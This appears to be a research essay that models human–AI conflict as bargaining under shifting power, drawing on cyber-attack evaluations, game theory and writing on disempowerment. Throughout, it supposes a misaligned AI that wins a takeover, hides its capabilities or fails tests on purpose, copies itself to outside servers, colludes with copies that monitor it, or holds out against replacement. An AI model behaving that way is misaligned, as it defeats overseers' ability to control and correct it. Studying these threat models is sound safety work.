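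Most of the 13.5-year wait comes as the AI side nears human strength. AI strength could triple at once, to about three-quarters of human strength, and its power would reach only about 0.25. The rise from there to equal strength would then have to take the full 13.5 years. The limit on growth in power is tightest while the AI side is weak. When the curve is steep, the limit on growth in capability is loosest at that stage, because a weak AI can become much more capable while its chance of winning hardly changes.

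Fast growth can cause conflict even while AI is far from parity. Suppose m = 4 and AI strength doubles every year, starting from a quarter of human strength. The first doubling adds almost nothing to AI's power, but humans who foresee parity after the second would rather fight at the start. Over those two years, the cumulative condition gives 0.45, which exceeds the limit of 0.25. The early growth is safe only if people expect developers to slow down before parity, which requires someone to know roughly where parity is.

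Humans can also slow the shift by getting stronger. If AI strength doubles from parity while human strength rises by half, the AI side ends up 1.33 times as strong as the humans. With m = 4, its chance of winning is then 0.76, compared with 0.94 if human strength had stayed the same. With m = 1, it is 0.57 instead of 0.67.

### Why power might jump

Some tasks fail unless every step succeeds. If an attack has 32 steps and each works with probability r, the whole attack works with probability r^32, which is about 3 per cent when r = 0.90, 19 per cent when r = 0.95 and 72 per cent when r = 0.99. A model that gets a little more reliable at everything could therefore go from almost always failing to usually succeeding within a generation or two. Attackers can often retry a failed step, which weakens the effect, but they can't retry if the attempt ends as soon as someone notices it.

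Another possible jump comes from automating AI research. Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* argues that a lab whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce by 100,000, and that these systems might develop vastly superhuman AI in under a year. The speedup depends heavily on whether the replacement is complete. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, and everything else had to wait for them, research could go at most ten times faster, however many AI systems helped. If people did a hundredth, it could go at most a hundred times faster. This limit disappears only when people have no tasks left to do, so a modest improvement in what AI can do might make research very much faster.

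Capability can grow continuously and still take the AI side from having almost no chance of winning to being dominant faster than a deal allows. Some abilities, like the indivisible sources of power that Fearon studied, may also be impossible for developers to hand over in part.

### Why power might rise smoothly

A takeover would also need things that intelligence doesn't supply quickly. An AI side would have to keep power stations, chip factories and data centres running, and people now do most of that work. In Chadefaux's formula, which combines material and immaterial strength, doubling an AI's know-how with no change in its material resources raises its strength by about 41 per cent if the two count equally. With m = 4, its power then goes from 0.50 to 0.80, instead of the 0.94 it would reach if its strength doubled. But if an AI side must be able to do some physical task, such as repairing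 its own hardware, its power might stay low until it could do that task and then jump.

Human responses should also reduce how much a gain in AI capability raises the AI's chance of winning, if people have time to respond. A comment on *The Problem*, a LessWrong essay that argues AI takeover is likely, points out that if AI systems about as good as human professionals exist for several years before wildly superhuman ones, the stronger systems will arrive in a very different world. By then, people could be using the earlier systems to find software flaws and watch for intruders. This is a good argument for slow growth, since people need the years between generations to respond this way, but it helps only if the earlier systems work for the defenders.

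If countries and companies differ in how well they defend themselves, the number that an AI could defeat would probably rise gradually with its strength. A full takeover, however, might require beating all of them, which is another chain of steps that must all succeed. With five independent defenders and m = 1 against each, an AI as strong as each defender beats all five about 3 per cent of the time, and one ten times as strong does so about 62 per cent of the time. Extra defenders make takeover much harder, but they do not guarantee that its probability rises gradually once the AI side is far ahead.

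### Simulated attacks in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run a test similar to the 32-step example. The test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

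If all 32 steps were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would mean that it completed each step about 95 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 would mean almost 98 per cent. That gain of about two percentage points per step would raise the share of runs finished from about one in five to almost half. In fact, Opus 4.6 finished none of its runs and Mythos Preview finished 3 in 10. Ten runs are too few to be sure, but probably a few steps were much harder than the rest and stopped most runs.

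AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems that the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, but together with the Cooling Tower result it looks like real improvement. A limit on how often developers may release new models would not have covered this improvement, because it came without a new release.

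Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI later counted 3 of 10. Models also got further when AISI let them process more text, and they were still improving at the largest amount it tried. An AI's strength in a conflict would therefore depend partly on how much computing it could use, including how many copies it could run.

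AISI then built a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168 in computing.

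This looks like a threshold, since success went from never to always between one model and a newer one. The same change of model looks gradual on another set of tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. Success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

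The two results are compatible. Zero Energy is a single network, and a model that can solve it once can probably do so again, so eleven successes don't amount to getting past eleven separate obstacles. Irregular's figures average over many obstacles of varying difficulty, and such an average tends to rise smoothly even if models start to get past each one suddenly. AI power would jump if takeover depended on one decisive obstacle, but would rise more smoothly if takeover depended on many and getting past some of them already helped in a conflict. We can't tell from either test which case is closer to the truth.

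### From a network to a takeover

Zero Energy was also easier than a real attack, given the caveats listed in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some Windows security features, and no security team was watching or responding. The models only had to recover the key to one administrator account. A mistake in the network's setup also let them reach internal services that AISI had meant to protect. In The Last Ones, models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

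Some of these caveats suggest that the test may understate what AI can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks better tools, bigger budgets or human help could improve the results. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

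The most serious gap for estimating power is that the simulated network has no security team. Hirshleifer drew his curves by raising one side's strength while holding the other's fixed. A test on a simulated network does the same, so it measures how far an AI can get before the other side does anything. Real defenders would disconnect machines, change passwords and restore backups once they noticed an attack. They could also prepare by fixing known flaws within hours instead of days, monitoring continuously and rehearsing a response, as Haigh advises.

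Taking over a network is also a small part of taking over a society. An AI side would have to keep control for years while people tried to cut its power supply. It would also need to start the conflict for its own reasons, whereas AISI told the models what to attack. These tests therefore measure one component of strength better than they measure p. A model that fails them probably lacks a useful means of takeover, unless it is failing on purpose, but a model that passes might still have almost no chance of winning.

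### Published estimates of takeover

Estimates of the chance of takeover itself are much harder to find, and few seem to give a separate figure for each level of capability. Planned Obsolescence reports that thoughtful commentators put the chance of AI overthrowing humanity anywhere from under 5 per cent to over 90 per cent. These figures usually combine several questions, such as whether AI will be misaligned, whether it will try to take over and whether it would succeed. Someone who says 5 per cent might think that a very capable AI would win half of all conflicts but start one only a tenth of the time. The relevant number for bargaining would be the 50 per cent chance of winning.

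Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, estimated the likelihood of an AI takeover by starting from the frequencies of past events it might resemble. He found that AI gaining control over the world looked considerably more likely than human extinction, but he calls the exercise rough and dependent on subjective judgments. The method is also little help in judging the pace of capability growth, because it cannot distinguish one generation of superhuman AI from the next.

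*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes using an AI's chance of beating its human or AI overseers in realistic test games to estimate its chance of escaping human control. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* models whether oversight can keep up with AI, and found no earlier quantitative treatment of that question.

Developers sort models into capability levels defined by tasks. OpenAI calls a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, for example, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", and said after preliminary tests of Astra, then still unreleased, that it could not rule out Critical. A move to a higher level is a useful warning, but we can't tell from it whether p went from 0.001 to 0.002 or from 0.05 to 0.40, and only the second increase would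 threaten a deal.

Even rough estimates of p for successive models would help more than a single number. Suppose a panel of experts put p at 1 per cent for one generation and 10 per cent for the next, an 11-fold increase in the odds. If the following generation brings an equally large gain in strength, either contest function multiplies the odds by 11 again, and p reaches 55 per cent. If conflict would destroy a fifth of the stakes, the step from 1 to 10 per cent is within Powell's limit, but the step from 10 to 55 is far outside it. A developer who looked only at the first rise of nine points might think there was plenty of room left.

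Experts' disagreement about an AI's chance of winning might matter less than it seems. If m = 4, raising that chance from 5 per cent to 90 per cent takes only about a 3.6-fold increase in strength, or fewer than two doublings. Two people could therefore nearly agree about what an AI can do and still disagree completely about whether it would win. If strength doubles every generation, the optimist should expect the danger the pessimist sees now to arrive within two generations.

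## Do many copies, wide use and economic dependence strengthen the AI's hand?

The AI side can gain power even if nobody trains a new model. Developers can run more copies of an existing model, give those copies more access to important systems, and sell them to more of the economy. More copies and more access raise the AI side's chance of winning a conflict. Wide use also makes people depend on AI, so they would lose more by switching it off. That dependence strengthens the AI side in a negotiation even if it would certainly lose a conflict.

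### More copies

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once. An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own. Running ten times as many would take more chips but no new training.

How much extra copies add to the AI side's power depends on how much strength they bring and how sharply strength affects the chance of winning. Suppose the AI side's chance starts at 1 per cent. If strength grows in proportion to the number of copies and the curve is shallow (m = 1 in the ratio form), ten times as many copies raise that chance to about 9 per cent. Copies probably get in each other's way, so strength might grow only with the square root of their number. The chance then rises to 3 per cent with m = 1, but to 50 per cent with a steeper curve (m = 4). If conflict would destroy a fifth of the stakes, no deal could survive the jump from 1 to 50 per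 cent.

These figures assume that the copies act together. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that copies with identical goals amount to a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. This matters most when developers use copies to guard other copies. If ten independent guards each have a 10 per cent chance of betraying their employer, the chance that all of them do is one in ten billion. If they are ten copies of one model, it could be close to one in ten. Copies with different instructions may behave quite differently, though, so the real figure is probably between the two.

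Copies also change as developers and customers adapt them, and some versions spread faster than others. Mohseni assumes that versions multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. A version that leaves a fifth of its resources to people then spreads more slowly than one that leaves them nothing, unless the second version's expected penalty is more than a fifth of its resources. If monitors catch the second version half the time and take away 30 per cent of its resources, its expected penalty is only 15 per cent, so it still spreads faster.

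Drawing the monitors from the AI population they monitor creates a tipping point. Suppose honest monitors would catch a selfish version 80 per cent of the time and take away half its resources. Selfish versions then die out if they start as less than half the population and take over if they start as more. At present, developers and customers choose which versions to run, and Mohseni also counts dropping a version as a penalty. His result is therefore mostly a warning about what could happen if developers and customers stopped checking.

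### More access

An AI with an administrator's account does not have to break in. In the earlier example of a 32-step attack, a model that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time completes the attack about 3 per cent of the time. If its employer has already given it the access it would gain from the first 20 steps, it has only 12 steps left and succeeds 28 per cent of the time, even though its ability has not improved.

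AI developers already give their own models a lot of access. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure how carefully people check the code. But a model that writes most of a developer's software has many more chances to hide a flaw than one that only answers questions.

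Use elsewhere is growing more slowly. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to US Census Bureau figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. Only 37 per cent of firms reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before. So most firms could probably still switch AI off without losing much.

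### The double effect of dependence

As people come to rely on AI, a conflict would destroy more, so under Powell's one-step condition a deal can survive larger shifts in power. But the AI side can also demand more, because people will concede more to avoid losing the AI.

Suppose again that each side has its own loss from conflict. The human side will then concede any share up to the AI side's power plus the human loss. The table uses p = 0.10, patient parties and a loss of 0.07 for the AI side.

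| Human loss from conflict | Largest gain in AI power a deal can survive | Most the AI side can demand now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Each additional point of dependence makes the deal one point safer and lets the AI side ask for one point more. In the bottom row, an AI with a 10% chance of winning could hold out for half of everything.

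Dependence protects a deal only if it comes before the shift in power. People deciding whether to act today compare today's loss from conflict with the terms they expect later. If conflict would lose them 0.03 now and 0.40 in five years, a 15-point rise in AI power over those years still breaks the deal, because they lose so little by acting now. If the AI side makes all the offers, growth in dependence weakens the deal just as growth in power does. People would then have reason to act early even if the AI side's chance of winning never changed. They also have a milder option than conflict, which is to avoid becoming so dependent.

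How badly people could do depends on whether they can go back to working without AI. Suppose output was 1 before AI and is 1.25 with it, and that people would certainly win any conflict. If they could go back at once, the AI side could demand at most 0.25, which would leave them no worse off than before. But if firms have since let go of the staff who knew how to do the work, switching AI off might leave output at only 0.8. The AI side could then demand 0.45, and people would be right to accept the remaining 0.8, although they would have had 1 if they had never adopted AI.

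### What the AI needs from people

AI systems also depend on people to run power stations, make chips and repair data centres. Mohseni uses θ (theta) for an AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce alone if it held all resources. At θ = 0, it can produce nothing without people, and at θ = 1, people add nothing to its output.

Suppose the AI doesn't care about people at all. If it leaves them a share x of resources, and that is enough to keep them working, it produces 1 − x of its full output. Alone, it would produce a share θ of its full output, so it gains from cooperating only if x is below 1 − θ. If people need a third of resources to live as well as they did before AI, both sides can gain only while θ is below two-thirds. This is the main part of Mohseni's Theorem 1. Capability doesn't affect the condition, because an AI that is ten times as capable produces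 ten times as much both with people's help and without it.

People can also threaten to do damage. Mohseni uses γ (gamma) for the output the AI would lose if bargaining failed, again as a fraction of its full output. An uncaring AI will then concede up to 1 − θ + γ. If θ = 0.9 and γ = 0.3, it will concede up to 0.4, which is enough for people who need a third. But this AI would do better if there were no people, so Mohseni does not count the arrangement as mutually beneficial.

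People may not gain from a deal even when both sides could. An AI with all the bargaining power would leave people with whatever they would have if talks failed, or with just enough to keep them working, whichever is more. Either could be less than they had before AI, even if the AI could do nothing without them. In Mohseni's worked example, the AI gets better at bargaining as it becomes more independent, and people fall below their old standard of living when θ is only about 0.34. Across the 16,384 combinations of assumptions he tried, a mutually beneficial division existed in 62 per cent, but an uncaring AI agreed to one in only 37 per cent. He warns that these percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges he chose.

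When Mohseni calls the relationship unstable, he means that people may stop being better off than they were before AI, not that peace will break down. A deal can be self-enforcing and still fail his test, like the one in the example above where people accepted 0.8.

His results on the transition also link the AI's independence to a halt, a milder form of conflict. If people would halt the move to more capable AI at one level of independence, they would also halt it at every higher level. Letting AI take over the work that keeps it running therefore makes a halt more likely, unless the AI can credibly promise better terms.

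### Will the AI stop needing people?

Mohseni assumes that θ rises with capability, but it also depends on where people use AI. A very capable model can't run a chip factory until somebody builds the robots and gives it control. He accepts that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case the AI might go on depending on them. The history of working animals is a discouraging precedent, since most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles had taken over their work.

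Mohseni also assumes that γ shrinks as the AI produces more, because a given amount of damage then matters less to it. This is reasonable if people can only threaten a particular building. It is less convincing if they can cut off half the electricity, which would presumably halve the output of a strong AI as well as a weak one. In that case, γ would fall only as the AI learned to protect its supplies. Mohseni recommends preserving people's ability to do this kind of damage.

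Economic growth also helps people in his model, because they need a smaller share of resources when each unit produces more. In his formula, they need a third if AI makes resources three times as productive in their hands, and a thirtieth if it makes them thirty times as productive. With θ = 0.95, the AI would concede up to a twentieth, which is too little in the first case and enough in the second. But it would have no reason to offer that much if it had all the bargaining power.

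Mohseni grants one more exception, for an AI that could get everything it wanted without touching what people have. People would then lose nothing if talks failed. He doubts this would last, since an AI with open-ended goals would compete for land, energy and materials even if it never attacked anyone.

### Can trade keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful. They think the law could make peace worthwhile by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can.

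In their model, each side gets 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. A side that attacks an unprepared rival gets 5,000, and the rival gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each. A right not to be deleted might not fix this. It would have to give the AI more than 1,000 while leaving people more than 3,000, which is impossible if attacking an unprepared rival yields only 3,999. People would also get nothing in return for granting such a right, so they would be tempted to take it back.

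Trade, by contrast, makes both sides richer. Each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and a court can enforce it because so little is at stake. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than 5,000, so Salib and Goldstein conclude that both would do better to keep trading than to attack.

This conclusion leaves out discounting, which limits the total value of an endless series of trades because later ones count for less. They think discounting would only increase the number of trades needed, but it can also mean that no number is enough. If payoffs lose about 5 per cent of their value a year, daily trades are worth about 21,900, but weekly trades are worth only about 3,100, too little to ever make up for the 5,000. Daily trades would be worth only about 1,000 to a model that cared about its own future gains and expected to be in use for a year on average. Contract rights would therefore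 do little for models that developers replace quickly, unless the models also had some protection against replacement or could leave their property to successors with similar goals.

Trade also doesn't remove the fear of attack. In the same model, a side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. So trade can make peace the best outcome for both sides without making either side confident that the other will keep it.

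Some evidence suggests that trade reduces conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims also have less interfaith conflict today. But neither side in these cases could copy itself or expect to stop needing the other within a few years.

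Salib and Goldstein reply to that last worry with comparative advantage. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the job better, because doing the work itself would use computing it wanted for its own goals. People don't need chips to live, so employing them would not use up what the AI lacked. An AI short of energy would have no such reason to employ people, because they need energy too, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would want to seize the world's power production. This distinction may not last. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, notes that if energy can be turned into computing, it might be profitable to starve people to make more AI.

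Trade could also change the balance of power. Computing is one of the main things an AI would want to buy, and more computing would let it run more copies. Even small, legal purchases could add up to a shift that no deal would survive. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems the right to copy themselves without oversight, because their numbers could soon exceed ours by orders of magnitude. They also oppose rights to self-improvement and to broad privacy. Their proposal for peace through trade therefore seems to depend on people keeping control over AI growth.

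### Losing control without a conflict

People might lose their influence without ever bargaining with AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour and about 70 per cent of spending is by consumers, so companies mostly make what working people want. If AI did the work, this might no longer be true. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens less, as some oil-rich governments do now. It could also replace soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, with automated forces that might not.

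Economic dependence on AI can grow without anyone planning it. Companies that insist on human oversight may lose business to companies that don't. Young people may stop training for work they expect AI to take over, and firms may stop teaching it, so the skills needed to manage without AI could disappear before AI is good enough to replace them. Wages might rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, giving little warning.

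Governments could respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this would leave people dependent on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. The danger seems real, though perhaps less certain than they suggest. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions may survive if they are strong before the money arrives.

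*Gradual Disempowerment* relies mostly on historical comparisons, and we have no direct evidence of how a society would behave if it didn't need human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume AI progress will continue without interruption. A long enough pause in capability growth might make that assumption false. But if the pause came after AI could do most jobs, companies could keep replacing people with the models they had.

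Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could drift away from what people want even if every AI system did what its users asked. A deal with a misaligned AI would not prevent this drift. Preventing it would require some control over how widely people use AI.

### Is use easier to limit than capability?

Use is in some ways easier to control than capability. A developer can count the copies it runs and list the systems they can reach, but it has to infer capability from tests that a model might fail on purpose. Mohseni advises against basing a decision to halt only on capability, since this rewards hiding it, and suggests tracking how much AI still needs people. A developer can also cancel an account in minutes, but it can't easily remove a model's knowledge of how to attack a network. Limits on use can also be selective. A government might allow AI to write software but require people to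 run power stations and chip factories, which would keep θ down.

But far more people would have to cooperate, because a few companies train the most capable models while millions of firms and households decide how to use them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that managing a gradual loss of control would depend in large part on how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't control how many copies others run. Outsiders may find it hardest to see how a developer uses its own models, even though those models could have access to its most sensitive systems.

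A limit on use also leaves the capable model in existence, so the AI side's power could jump as soon as someone lifted the limit. Suppose that power is 0.05 under the limit and would be 0.40 without it, a gain of 0.35. If conflict would destroy a fifth of the stakes, a deal between patient parties can survive an expected gain of up to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so it holds only if people think the chance that someone lifts the limit is below 0.25/0.35, or about 70 per cent. If conflict would destroy only a twentieth, the deal can survive an expected gain of about 0.05, and the chance must be below about 15 per cent. These figures are the best case, because they assume people keep everything the AI side couldn't win by fighting.

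Limits on AI use would be easiest to impose now, before most firms rely on it. Later, enforcing them would mean taking away tools people had built their work around. Companies could also protect themselves by keeping staff who can work without AI and practising regularly, as hospitals do for computer failures. This would cost money every year, and companies would see the benefit only if something went wrong.

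Such practice would also make a deal easier to break. If it cut the human loss from 0.25 to 0.03, the most the AI side could demand would fall from 0.35 to 0.13, but the largest gain in power the deal could survive would also fall, from 0.32 to 0.10. People who want good terms from AI as well as peace should therefore also want capability to grow more slowly.

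## What happens when neither side can see how fast power is shifting?

The growth limits worked out so far assume that both sides know how strong the AI side is and how strong it will soon be. Nobody knows this about real AI systems. Political scientists have studied the same problem in rivalries between states, mostly over nuclear weapons, and found that it can either start a war or delay one.

### Arming in secret

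According to Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014), most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to build up military strength rather than from economic growth. A rival who can see the decision can respond to it.

The game has two periods. A weaker state, the target, decides whether to spend k on weapons that would make it stronger in the second period. Its rival, which may not notice, then either attacks or offers a division of the benefits. In peace, the rival gives the target whatever the target could get by fighting, so a stronger target gets g more. An attack destroys an amount c but leaves the target as weak as before.

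The size of the shift affects both sides' incentives. The target gains from arming only if δg > k, and the rival gains from a preventive attack only if δg > c. If either condition fails, the two sides keep the peace.

If both hold and the rival notices every build-up, there is still peace, because the target knows that arming would provoke an attack and waste the k it spent. But if the rival might miss a build-up, seeing no evidence of one doesn't prove that the target isn't arming. If the rival never attacked without evidence, the target would be tempted to arm. If the rival always attacked, even without evidence, the target would gain nothing by arming, and the rival would then have no reason to attack. So the target arms some of the time, and the rival sometimes attacks without evidence.

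The figures below come from arithmetic on a simplified version of this game, using the illustrative values δ = 0.9, g = 0.4, k = 0.05 and c = 0.1.

| Chance of noticing a build-up | Target arms | Rival attacks after seeing nothing | War against a target that was not arming | War against a target that was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28% | 86% | 62% | 24% |
| 50% | 43% | 72% | 41% | 37% |
| 80% | 66% | 31% | 10% | 57% |
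| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Better detection makes mistaken wars rarer, but until it is very good it also makes arming more common, because a rival who sees no sign of arming is more reassured and the target takes advantage of that. The outcome shifts abruptly to peace once the chance of detecting arming passes 1 − k/(δg), which is 86 per cent here.

Making war less destructive can lead to more attacks on targets that are not arming. If c falls from 0.1 to 0.02 and the rival notices half of all build-ups, the chance of war against a target that was not arming rises from 41 to 65 per cent. The threat of war now deters most targets from arming, but the rival still attacks just as often when it sees no build-up, so more of its attacks hit targets that were not arming. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that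 are not arming.

Their case is the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The United States justified it largely by claiming that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons of mass destruction, but afterwards found no stockpiles or active nuclear programme. Iraq had run a secret nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and UN inspectors had been out of the country from late 1998 until November 2002, so a lack of evidence was not very reassuring. American leaders also expected a quick victory.

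The Iraq case fits only partly. Inspectors had returned before the invasion and had reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. A government worried mainly about what it couldn't see might have let them continue inspecting. Other motives probably mattered, and it is hard to tell a state that attacks because the evidence is ambiguous from one that had already decided to attack.

### A rise with no known date

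In other cases everyone knows that a rival is trying to grow stronger, but not when it will succeed. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, ask why Harry Truman let the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb. In June 1946 he wrote himself a note about stocking up on atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin, yet he did nothing to stop the Soviet programme, which tested its first bomb in 1949. Bas and Coe think American leaders held back partly because they expected the Soviets to take much longer.

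In their model, one side already has a new weapon and the other has a chance λ of getting it in each period. Applied to AI, the weapon becomes a jump in the AI side's power from p to p + S. Conflict would lose the human side c in that period and every later one, and would lose the two sides C between them. The human side starts a preventive conflict if

λδ(S − C)/(1 − δ) > p + c.

A possible jump in power provokes conflict only if it is larger than the two sides' combined losses, as in Powell's model for patient parties, and also likely enough. Suppose p = 0.10, δ = 0.95 and each side would lose 0.1 in a conflict. A possible jump to 0.60 then provokes conflict only if its chance is above about 3.5 per cent per period. For a jump to 0.40, the chance must be above 10.5 per cent, and a jump to 0.30 never provokes conflict. The declining side acts on what it expects, so it may attack when no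 jump was coming, or do nothing just before a large one.

A weapons programme's chance of succeeding in a given period usually rises as it advances. Bas and Coe show that the case for attacking then gets stronger each period, so the declining side may put off war and its losses until its rival seems close. The rival may succeed before then, and it has good reason to hide its progress. If humans in the example could watch every step towards the jump, they would know when it was one period away and would then fight to prevent any jump more than about a point larger than the combined losses. If they could see none of the steps and estimated a steady 3 per cent chance per period, they would never fight, and the jump would come.

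Hidden progress can keep the peace, at the expense of the side that is losing power. A side can't reassure the other by saying its progress is slow, because it would say the same if its progress were fast. Bas and Coe note that such messages are credible only if the other side can check them.

### What a long silence means

When a rival hides its progress, the watching side can still draw inferences from how long nothing has happened. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models a weapons programme that passes through an early and a late stage, with the watching state seeing its progress only now and then. If the two sides have made no deal, the watching state waits until success seems imminent and then attacks, sometimes mistakenly.

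The proofs by Bas and Coe give the watching state's exact estimate of the chance that a programme is in its late stage. Suppose an early programme has a 20 per cent chance of reaching the late stage in each period, and a late one has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. The estimate is 18 per cent after one period without news, 59 per cent after five and 80 per cent after ten, so the watching state grows more alarmed even though it has seen nothing happen.

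Silence is less alarming when the last stage is quick. Suppose a programme has a 5 per cent chance of reaching the late stage in each period, and a 20 per cent chance of succeeding in each period once there. The estimated probability that it is in the late stage then never rises above about 21 per cent, because a programme that had reached that stage would probably have succeeded by now.

These calculations assume that everyone sees a success immediately. If an AI would use a dangerous ability as soon as it had one, a year without incident would be reassuring. But a patient misaligned AI might hide such an ability for years, so a year without incident is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, and careful humans should become more worried as models improve and nothing happens.

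Bas and Coe also find that policies meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, by delaying programmes or improving monitoring, may encourage it instead. This is probably because a state that trusts its monitoring can wait longer before acting against a rival's programme, which makes it safer for the rival to start one. Similarly, AI developers with good tests might be tempted to push capability further, expecting to detect any danger in time.

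### When doubt calms and when it provokes

Whether uncertainty leads to preventive action depends largely on whether the rising side can choose to grow stronger in secret. If growth is coming anyway and only its date is unknown, the danger is spread over many years, so waiting one more year usually looks better than fighting. If the rising side can secretly choose to grow, it has more reason to do so when its rival is known for waiting, so the rival has to attack sometimes on suspicion.

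*Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that commitment problems cause some wars, but fewer than earlier models predict. Those models assume that states foresee shifts in power, but states have to estimate them from past and present capabilities, and their estimates can be wrong. Tests on power shifts and wars between states support this argument. However, states can usually base their estimates of a neighbour's growth on decades of similar growth, and AI has no comparable record. If past AI models are a poor guide to the next one, there is less reason to expect uncertainty to reduce conflict between humans and AI.

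Uncertainty is more dangerous when each side has its own estimate. Goldstein expects humans and AI to disagree about the odds because AI capabilities are hard to measure. A deal is possible only if the AI side's estimate of its own power exceeds the humans' estimate by no more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the stakes that conflict would destroy. If conflict would destroy a fifth of the stakes, the limit is 25 percentage points. If it would destroy a twentieth, the limit is about 5 points, and two reasonable sides could easily disagree by more than that.

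### The same problems with AI

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the rising side knows whether it is arming. AI developers decide when to train a system but often don't know how much stronger it will be, so Bas and Coe's random jump in power describes their position better. Suppose each generation has a 5 per cent chance of raising the AI side's power from 0.10 to 0.60, with the same losses as before and payoffs that lose 5 per cent of their value for each year of delay. Humans then do better by fighting if developers release a generation every year, but by waiting if releases are at least 17 months apart.

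When growth was predictable, the number of releases hardly mattered, only the speed of total growth. Here, spacing releases out helps because each one carries a chance of a jump. But that chance may depend more on how much computing goes into a model than on how many models there are. A developer who saved up for one huge release every three years might then face a much higher chance of a jump each time.

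The AI side could also gain power secretly, by concealing what it can do or by copying itself to outside servers. This would probably take far fewer resources than a nuclear programme. If k were 0.01 instead of 0.05 in the earlier game, then to deter such attempts humans would have to notice 97 per cent of them, instead of 86 per cent. Humans might act preventively by rolling back to an older model. They would lose little by doing so, so they would often roll back models that had hidden nothing. Each mistake might seem minor to the developer, but later models would learn from it that keeping a deal doesn't protect them.

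In a separate paper on deals to stop nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe find that states are more likely to reach a deal when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success than in between. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will turn down an early offer. A model that expected to remain in use until it was powerful might also hold out for a better deal.

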